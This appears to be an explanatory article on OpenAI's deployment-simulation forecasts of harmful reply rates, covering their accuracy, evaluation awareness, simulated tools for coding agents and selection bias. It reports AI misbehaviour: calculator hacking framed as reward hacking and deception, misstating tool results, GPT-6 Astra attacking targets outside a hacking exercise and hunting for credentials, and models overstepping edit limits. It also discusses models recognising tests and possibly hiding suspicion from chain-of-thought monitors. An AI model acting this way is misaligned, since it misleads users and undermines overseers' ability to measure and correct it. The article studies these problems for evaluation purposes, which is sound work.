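Most of the published comparisons use multiplicative error. Because a rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, Williams and colleagues first add half a case to every count, replacing *K* cases in *N* replies with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). For the formal tests they chose a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives the rate as *p* and the live sample contains *K* harmful replies out of *N*, the score is

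loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The loss is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. It gives common harms far more weight than multiplicative error does. Forecasting half the true rate adds 100 times as much to the loss for a harm that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

For each category, the researchers subtracted the baseline's loss from the simulation's, and they averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore tried every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. The *p*-value is the share of combinations whose average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual average.

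### When the forecasts were made

The researchers filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts with a public registry on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but their measurement dates imply that the model was released on 5 March. Their two-week measurement window opened on 12 March, and they define it as starting seven days after release. A difference in time zones might explain the one-day discrepancy.

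After GPT-5.4's release, the team made the simulation more realistic. On 20 April, more than six weeks after the release, it filed new forecasts, which became the main ones for GPT-5.4. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the team couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them. However, these forecasts don't show that OpenAI could have produced equally good ones in time to decide whether to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

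After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was a programming error in the hard-case estimates. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the *p*-values at each stage, where a small value favours the simulation.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against hard cases |
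|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first registration | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never passed the test against the previous model's rates. Its final result against hard cases is just under the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but the researchers don't treat it as confirmatory because they corrected the baseline after seeing the answers. The June and July 2026 versions of their paper give the same figures.

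### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. The nine categories with hard cases, followed over three releases, give 27 comparisons. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard cases did so in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which both methods predicted would become rarer but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

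The simulation's lead over hard cases is less impressive when the results are broken down. Three of the hard cases' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any hard case, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of ten right and the hard cases seven of ten. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the hard cases nine, both close to chance. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, both methods got seven of nine directions right.

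Another weakness of forecasting from hard-case scores is that they can change when OpenAI revises its graders or test material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the hard cases for non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 on 7.7% and GPT-5.4 on none. Based on these scores, the fitted line forecast a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gave GPT-5.1's failure rate in the same category as 1.0%, which eliminated most of the apparent improvement.

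The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
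| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results. GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. OpenAI had no hard-case set for this behaviour. However, eight of the 11 forecasts for forbidden content were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

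OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so about half of them came within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any method that predicts a much higher rate for fabricated facts than for extremism will get much of that correlation, because the gap between those two rates is so large in every model.

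For GPT-5.4 alone, the simplest baseline, carrying over GPT-5.2's rates, was hard to beat. Its median error would also have been a factor of about 1.5. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the baseline, but its worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about five for the baseline.

A few common harms determined the result of the formal test. The simulation gained most in the category of lying about tools. It lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would fall by half but the rate rose by a fifth. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The copying error mattered so much because it affected fabricated facts, the most common category.

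Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favors a baseline that predicts no change, and that their simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when rates change little. The simulation had a smaller error than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI considers these 11 categories the most important to get right before a release, which is reasonable because developers don't need a warning when rates will stay the same.

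However, this comparison is biased towards the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in categories whose rates moved by that much or more. Nobody can identify those categories before the release. In the other nine categories, the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in only three. A large forecast change is a good reason to investigate, but its size is a poor guide to what will happen, and a forecast of little change is a weak reason for reassurance.

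### Extremism, where the hard cases showed nothing

Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 failed on any hard case for extremism, so this baseline predicted no change. In live traffic, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. The simulated rate also rose, from 0.7 to 1.3, which counts as a correct prediction.

A hard-case set reveals a new problem only if the candidate fails on the conversations in it. GPT-5.1 evidently produced extremist content in other conversations. A random sample of prefixes may include some of those conversations, even if nobody suspected that extremism was a weak point.

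This success rests on very few cases. If each simulation used about 200,000 prefixes, rates of 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000 correspond to roughly one and two flagged replies, after subtracting the added half case. The prediction was correct because of one more flagged reply, which could easily have been luck. The live figures also rest on few cases, since 2.0 per 100,000 is only four in 200,000 replies. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 doesn't fit a sample of that size, because a single case would be 0.5 per 100,000.

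GPT-5.4 provides firmer evidence. Its live rate of 4.6 per 100,000 would be about 30 cases in 700,000 replies, so the increase from GPT-5.2's rate of just under 1 per 100,000 is unlikely to be chance. The hard cases again produced no failures, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.1. The simulation's forecast of 1.3 correctly showed an increase but was less than a third of the real rate.

### Calculator hacking

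Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web. For example, if someone asks what $1,000 will be worth after ten years at 4% interest, the model types the calculation into the browser tool, gets $1,480, and treats this as a search result. The number may be right, but the user has been misled about where it came from. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI describes the behaviour as using a calculator tool to avoid citations and classes it as deceptive.

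OpenAI describes this behaviour as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of that, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they think engineers can reduce.

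### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that a simulation can reveal a new kind of failure. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5's conversations, their automated audit identified the behaviour. They conclude that the audit would have identified it before the release.

This does show that old conversations can bring out new behaviour. GPT-5's users had never seen calculator hacking, but their questions led GPT-5.1 to do it. The candidate writes its own replies, so the failure need not appear in the old logs.

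The result is much weaker evidence about how many new failures an audit would catch. The researchers ran this audit after they knew about calculator hacking, and the behaviour was common enough to turn up many times in a large sample. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the period, so they have no second case to test the audit on. They call the result limited evidence. They also looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, so the result doesn't cover new kinds of forbidden content.

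The researchers had registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at or above 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies in live traffic. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies contains 20 cases on average and has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. Their audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found nothing new. The calculation assumes that the audit recognises every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the study tested only for calculator hacking.

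OpenAI tried a more direct test on the monitor it uses for its employees' coding agents. The monitor's instructions describe known kinds of misbehaviour, and it rates each case from 0 to 4 for severity. The researchers took serious cases, rated 3, removed or stripped down the description of the relevant misbehaviour, and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of the cases at 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed more than half of these cases if the behaviour had been new. The company says it is developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

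### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI used representative conversations on a smaller scale before it published forecasts of harm. For GPT-5.2, it measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. In the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, it piloted estimates of how often replies would comply with policy for all 11 kinds of forbidden content. The estimate for harassment was 99.9534%, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies.

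These estimates matter because OpenAI published them at release, before the April revision. They look less accurate than the revised forecasts when compared with the live rates that Williams and colleagues later measured. Ten of the 11 were too low. The card's estimate for hate was 20 per 100,000, and the live rate was 39.0. For emotional reliance, the estimate was 10 and the live rate was 32.1. OpenAI expected eight of the 11 rates to be lower than GPT-5.2's, but six of those eight rose.

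The comparison is rough because OpenAI's sampling or measurement changed. GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content is about 60 per 100,000 in the card and 88.7 in the later paper. OpenAI warned in the card that the estimates were imperfect, and used them mainly to look for serious deterioration. It concluded that very significant increases were unlikely, but in the later measurements, hate and emotional reliance both more than doubled, and lying about tools tripled.

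The estimates describe the model alone, but in the live product, other safeguards can stop a harmful reply after the model has begun or finished writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can interrupt an answer, and another system that scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe replies in real time.

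It is unclear how many harmful replies these safeguards stop. At a model-level rate of 50 harassing replies per 100,000, users would see five if safeguards stop nine in ten, and 45 if they stop one in ten. The safeguards also differ by subject and change between releases, so what users see can change even when the model-level rate stays constant. The live rates in the study don't resolve this, because Williams and colleagues don't report how many of the replies they counted were blocked before reaching anyone.

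In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant bias. By July, it considered the method more thoroughly validated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its release, OpenAI reported a comparison between simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5, rather than between a simulated rate and a live one as before. This cancels out any bias that affects both simulations equally.

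The harassment figures for GPT-5.4 show why this can help. The simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54. GPT-5.4's live rate was 63.4, so this forecast is much closer than the original 36.5, although the live rate rose instead of falling.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its content policies about as often as GPT-5.5 on average. Two forbidden-content categories showed a statistically significant change. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and didn't adjust for testing many categories. With that threshold, about one category in ten would appear to change even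 if nothing had. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar despite the increase in sexual content, because the absolute rate was low.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 29.2% of the hard cases involving gore, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the models' performance as otherwise similar. In the simulation, however, the only significant changes in forbidden content were in sexual content and mental health. Both results can be true if difficult requests for gore are too rare to affect the overall rate.

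Readers can't safely compare rates from different system cards. OpenAI forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But when it simulated both models the same way, harassment was not among the significant changes, so most of the drop must come from a change in measurement. OpenAI says it had altered the simulation too much to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against GPT-5.5's live traffic, and will prioritize making such checks possible in future. Freezing the graders protects a forecast only if the developer keeps the old version running until the comparison is finished.

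OpenAI reported how closely it could reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates by simulating that model on its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures help find faults in the simulation, but they aren't forecast errors, because they leave out any change in what people ask after a new model arrives.

As of early December 2026, no developer besides OpenAI, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appears to have published comparable forecasts, with rates stated in advance and then checked against live traffic. They may run such tests privately. Until another company publishes its results, it will be hard to tell how much of the error in OpenAI's forecasts comes from the method and how much from OpenAI's own software and users.

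## Whether models can tell replayed conversations from real use

A deployment simulation gives a good forecast only if the candidate model behaves in the simulation as it would with real users. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues that give a test away. Their argument can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

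1. Models behave differently when they recognise a test.
2. They usually recognise tests that people or programs have written.
3. They don't recognise conversations replayed from real use.
4. Replayed conversations therefore give truer rates of misbehaviour.

The conclusion can hold even if a model sometimes suspects a replay, because models sometimes suspect a test when they are talking to a real user. What matters is whether they are equally suspicious in both settings. Let *a* be the share of replies in which the model suspects a test, and *r* its rate of misbehaviour. If nothing else differs between the replay and live use,

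error in the replayed rate = (*a* in replay − *a* in live use) × (*r* when suspicious − *r* when not).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5 when it does. If it suspects a test in 1% of live conversations and 10% of replayed ones, it will misbehave in 19.9 of every 100,000 live replies and 18.5 of every 100,000 replayed ones. A forecast based on the replay would be about 7% too low. A written test that the model always recognises would give a rate of 5 per 100,000, a quarter of the live rate.

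### What models do when they suspect a test

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Hua and colleagues weakened behaviour linked to evaluation awareness and moved the model's outputs closer to those of ordinary use. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

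A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower the measured rate of bad behavior. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. The second possibility arose when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, the test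 overstates the danger.

A model's awareness that it is being tested sometimes makes little visible difference to its behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the company's o3 model through a stage of training aimed at improving its abilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, but in many of the tests it misbehaved as often as before or more often. Developers therefore can't adjust test results for awareness by a standard amount, which makes tests that the model doesn't recognise more valuable.

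### Three measures of awareness

One way to measure awareness is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on unprompted awareness, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it otherwise. This assumes that the question doesn't itself create suspicion and that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet verified.

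A second measure is how often a model states in its reasoning that it is being tested. A monitor, usually another model, checks the chain of thought for such statements. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

The third measure is metagaming, a term Schoen and Nitishinskaya borrow from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model is metagaming when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, beyond what the task describes. It can do this without believing that it is in a test, as when it follows a customer's instruction only because someone might check the logs.

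The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used the institute's own coding sessions as real-use examples for comparison, to test whether a model was reacting to the task or to the software environment around it.

### GPT-5.2 on ordinary chat

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2, using about 300,000 real conversations, between 224,000 and 300,000 replayed ones, and a range of written tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified the transcripts.

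| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

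In each of the written tests, including OpenAI's two private sets, the model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

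When asked to classify the conversations, the model gave very similar results for replayed and real ones. On the other two measures, it showed slightly less awareness in replayed conversations than in real use. It stated awareness in about 21 replies in replayed conversations and 54 in real use, in samples of 300,000, so the absolute difference is small even though the ratio is large.

The figures for written tests vary more than the table shows. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs came from a single test of whether the model would sabotage safety work. GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested in 43.7% of that test's runs, but in under 2% of the remaining runs. On the Literature QA test, the model classed 99.7% of transcripts as tests when asked, but the monitor found no metagaming in any of the 300 runs. A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working,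 so the 99–100% detection rates don't mean that awareness changed the results of every test.

Written tests have become more realistic, but models can still pick them out. Ahlqvist and colleagues studied audits in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the tool results for another. They showed the tested model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time. When the auditor drafted several versions of each action and revised them using feedback from a copy of the tested model, these rates rose to 6% and 7%.

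Starting from a real session seems to help much more. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continued real coding sessions that users had made public, with three models and three kinds of test instruction. In eight of the nine combinations, the continued sessions were about as realistic as the originals. Each comparison used only ten sessions, so it could have missed a modest difference.

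### When another model wrote the earlier replies

In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, so it might detect that the style isn't its own. The GPT-5.2 experiment didn't test this, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations.

Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it. They had six models judge real coding sessions that the same six models had produced. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the least test-like, and which model wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. When each judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages before rating the conversation, the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation. Rewriting the last reply, as deployment simulation does, therefore doesn't remove the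 traces of the older model.

This doesn't mean that models recognise replays as tests. The judges were reacting to differences between companies' models, whereas OpenAI replays conversations from its own earlier models, whose style is probably closer to the candidate's. Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the same model family for this reason. The problem would be greater for a developer that tested its model on another company's conversations.

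Newer models are also better at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues measured this as the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the 12 models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Later models may therefore recognise a replay that GPT-5.2 couldn't.

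### Simulating the tools an agent uses

In an ordinary chat, the prefix contains most of what the model needs. A coding agent also needs files, servers and databases, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change them. By the time a developer replays the task, other people have edited the files and a server that was failing may be working again. Giving the candidate live access would also be dangerous, because it could leak data or delete files during the test.

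OpenAI instead uses another model to simulate the tools. Suppose an employee asked a coding agent why a program had started failing its tests. In the replay, the candidate model runs the tests again. The simulator has a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original request, including files not yet saved to the shared project. It can run the command on that copy, in a container isolated from live systems, and return the actual output.

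Next, the candidate asks an internal server for an error log. The container can't supply the log, so the simulator checks whether the original agent made the same request. If it did, the simulator can return the same log or the same connection failure. Reproducing failures is important because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly stops working. If the request is new, the simulator can look up similar requests in a database of past tool calls, or query the server through a read-only connection. The original run becomes less useful as the candidate's approach departs from it.

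Williams and colleagues tested the simulator using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the shared beginning of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator ran without the aids and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all of them, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

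The low starting rate shows that the judge could spot a poor simulation, so the improvement is real. However, the researchers tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the simulator may have become better at fooling this judge than at fooling others. The judge also had a different task from the candidate. It could compare two endings side by side, which the candidate can't do, but it couldn't run another command to check whether something was odd.

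### Coding agents from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published this kind of test in April 2026, for GPT-5.5. The judge took the replay for the real run 47.5% of the time. OpenAI's monitor rated the severity of about 0.01% of runs as 3 out of 4, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. OpenAI found that minor problems were slightly more common with GPT-5.5, which more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

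The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the new model. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for coding agents. The judge mistook Sol's replays for real runs 42% of the time, a lower rate than for GPT-5.5. But the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at telling the two apart.

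GPT-6 Astra's September results were more favourable to the model and harder to interpret. The table gives fuller results for the 54,218 employee tasks on which OpenAI compared Astra with Sol.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged at severity 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Runs flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Runs with stated evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

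Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but there were so few flags that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for one behavior, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

The awareness figures weaken the case for replayed traffic. Astra's rate of stated awareness was about 13 times as high in the replay as in the original runs, where it was 0.76%. For GPT-5.2 in chat, the replay had shown no increase.

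OpenAI replied that the original runs came from a mixture of models, so their rate isn't a fair baseline for Astra. It considers the judge's results more informative. The judge mistook Astra's replays for real runs 42.6% of the time. After OpenAI also excluded every task on which either model had stated awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks.

The point about the baseline is fair. Astra may also suspect tests more often than older models in real use, in which case its suspicion wouldn't distort the forecast. To check this, OpenAI would have to compare how often Astra suspects a test in replays and in real use. OpenAI reports that rates of metagaming were almost identical in real use and simulation, which supports its view. But metagaming is supposed to include awareness of being tested, and OpenAI doesn't explain why metagaming barely changed while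 test awareness rose so much. Different monitors or samples might explain the difference.

The judge's score of 42.6% doesn't rule out that models can recognise some replays. If the judge could identify 15% of the replays with certainty and guessed at the rest, it would be fooled 42.5% of the time. The score is therefore consistent with Astra being right in all of the 9.6% of runs where it said it recognised the replay. The judge was also a different model, Sol, which stated awareness much less often than Astra did on the same tasks.

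The re-analysis is OpenAI's strongest point. Leaving out the runs where Astra wrote that it was being tested slightly increased its lead over Sol, from 53% to 57%, though that change depends on only a few flags. If Astra had looked safer only because it behaved well in those runs, the lead would have shrunk.

Replayed tasks still seem less recognisable to Astra than written tests do. In written scenarios by the safety lab Apollo Research, Astra stated that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. These rates of stated awareness are roughly four or five times those in OpenAI's replayed tasks, though the tasks and settings differ. For GPT-5.2, stated awareness was thousands of times as common in the scheming tests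 as in replayed chats. OpenAI found very little metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated chats, so replayed conversations are probably still harder to recognise than written tests. The difference is smaller for agent tasks, and it may shrink further as models get better at spotting faults in simulated tools.

### Awareness that a model doesn't state

OpenAI's re-analysis can only remove runs in which Astra wrote that it was being tested. If Astra never misbehaved when it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Sol did, it would have to suspect a test in 53% of runs to produce 34 serious flags instead of 73. That is more than five times the share in which it wrote that it was being tested. If suspicion only halved its misbehaviour, Astra would produce slightly more than 34 flags even if it suspected a test in every run. Unstated suspicion would therefore have to be common and greatly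 reduce misbehaviour to explain the whole improvement, but a rarer or weaker effect could explain part of it.

A fall in stated awareness also doesn't prove that a model has become less aware. In one test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and they can't yet tell which.

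Researchers are trying to build cases where they know whether a model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model made to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in words. A monitor looking for statements of awareness would find none, but researchers can use the sign to identify the runs in which the model recognised a test. They can then check whether another method, such as examining the model's internal signals, picks out the same runs. A method that works on this artificial model might still fail on one that learned to recognise tests without saying so in ordinary training.

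The problem also affects how OpenAI counts misbehaviour, because its monitor relies on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of wrongdoing. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, some of the drop in flags would reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. The monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's to explain the entire drop.

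METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, raised a similar concern in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

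## Whose conversations enter the sample and whose are missing

A forecast covers only the kinds of conversation that the developer could sample, even if the model treats replayed conversations exactly like live ones. Selection bias is the error that results when the sampled conversations differ systematically from the ones left out. Collecting more data reduces sampling noise, the chance variation between random samples, but it doesn't reduce selection bias.

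Suppose a chatbot produces harm in 20 of every 100,000 turns that the developer can sample, but in 52 of every 100,000 turns overall. A sample of 100,000 turns gives an estimate of around 20, with a standard error of about 4.5. Sampling ten million turns cuts the standard error to about 0.45 and narrows the 95% confidence interval to about 19 to 21, so the estimate looks very precise even though it is still 32 too low.

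### Who drops out before sampling begins

In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues left out conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, from OpenAI employees, and from ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. They also left out temporary chats, any conversation with a file attached, and all traffic from the coding agent Codex and from the API, which other companies use to build on the models.

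Even before these rules apply, the traffic lacks people who have never used the product. Their absence doesn't bias an estimate of harm to current users, but it could bias an estimate for the next model if that model attracts them.

People who have stopped using a chatbot are also missing from its recent traffic, and some may have left because it upset or misled them. Others stay but delete what they wrote. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Of those asked about deleting conversations, 46% had deleted emotionally sensitive ones, and of those asked about deleting an account, 25% had done so. If someone deletes a conversation before the developer draws its sample, the developer may be unable to replay it.

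According to Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, so people have to change a setting to opt out. At least two providers let one thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a person's opt-out for the whole conversation. A sample from those providers could therefore include a conversation that an opted-out person rated but none of their others.

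Temporary chats can be missing even when the person hasn't opted out. According to its *Temporary chat FAQ*, OpenAI doesn't use them to improve its models unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Some people choose them for their worst moments. One of Kwesi's participants liked being able to "scream into the void" without having to remember to delete the chat afterwards.

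Business and API customers use the same models for very different work. A parcel company's customer-service bot probably produces less sexual content than ChatGPT, while a companion app could produce far more. OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks don't make up for missing business and API traffic. The test of its tool simulator used only tasks for which the company had the full state of the code. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI treats such a replay mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

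Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with files because of technical limits in their software. The sample therefore lacks conversations where people upload a contract they don't understand or a photograph of a rash, as well as those with attacks hidden in documents. OpenAI separately tests harmful combinations of text and images, but those tests don't measure how often users run into failures of this kind.

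Conversations can also be in the sample without being properly counted, if they are in a language that the grader reads badly. Suppose that harm occurs in 20 of every 100,000 turns in every language, and that the grader catches 90% of it in most languages but only 45% in the languages that make up 30% of traffic. Ignoring false positives, the developer measures

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 9 = 15.3 per 100,000.

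If those languages grow to half of traffic, the measured rate drops to 13.5, although the model is no safer. The hate-speech detectors in the HateDay study had a similar gap. Newer graders may have a smaller one, but Williams and colleagues don't report results by language, so readers can't check.

### How far the missing part could move the rate

The overall rate depends on the excluded conversations as follows:

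overall rate = included share × included rate + excluded share × excluded rate.

The table shows the overall rate per 100,000 turns when the included rate is 20.

| Excluded rate | 95% of turns included | 80% included | 60% included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 24 | 36 | 52 |

If the sample covers 95% of turns, the rate among excluded turns would have to be 21 times the rate among included turns to make the overall rate double the sampled one. At 60% coverage, it would have to be only 3.5 times as high.

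The developer can set firm limits on the overall rate of harmful turns without knowing anything about the excluded turns, but the limits are too far apart to be of much use. With 60% of turns included, the overall rate would be 12 per 100,000 if no excluded turn were harmful and 40,012 per 100,000 if every excluded turn were. To narrow the range, the developer needs evidence about the excluded turns. If it can show that their rate is between half and twice the included rate, the overall rate is between 16 and 28 per 100,000.

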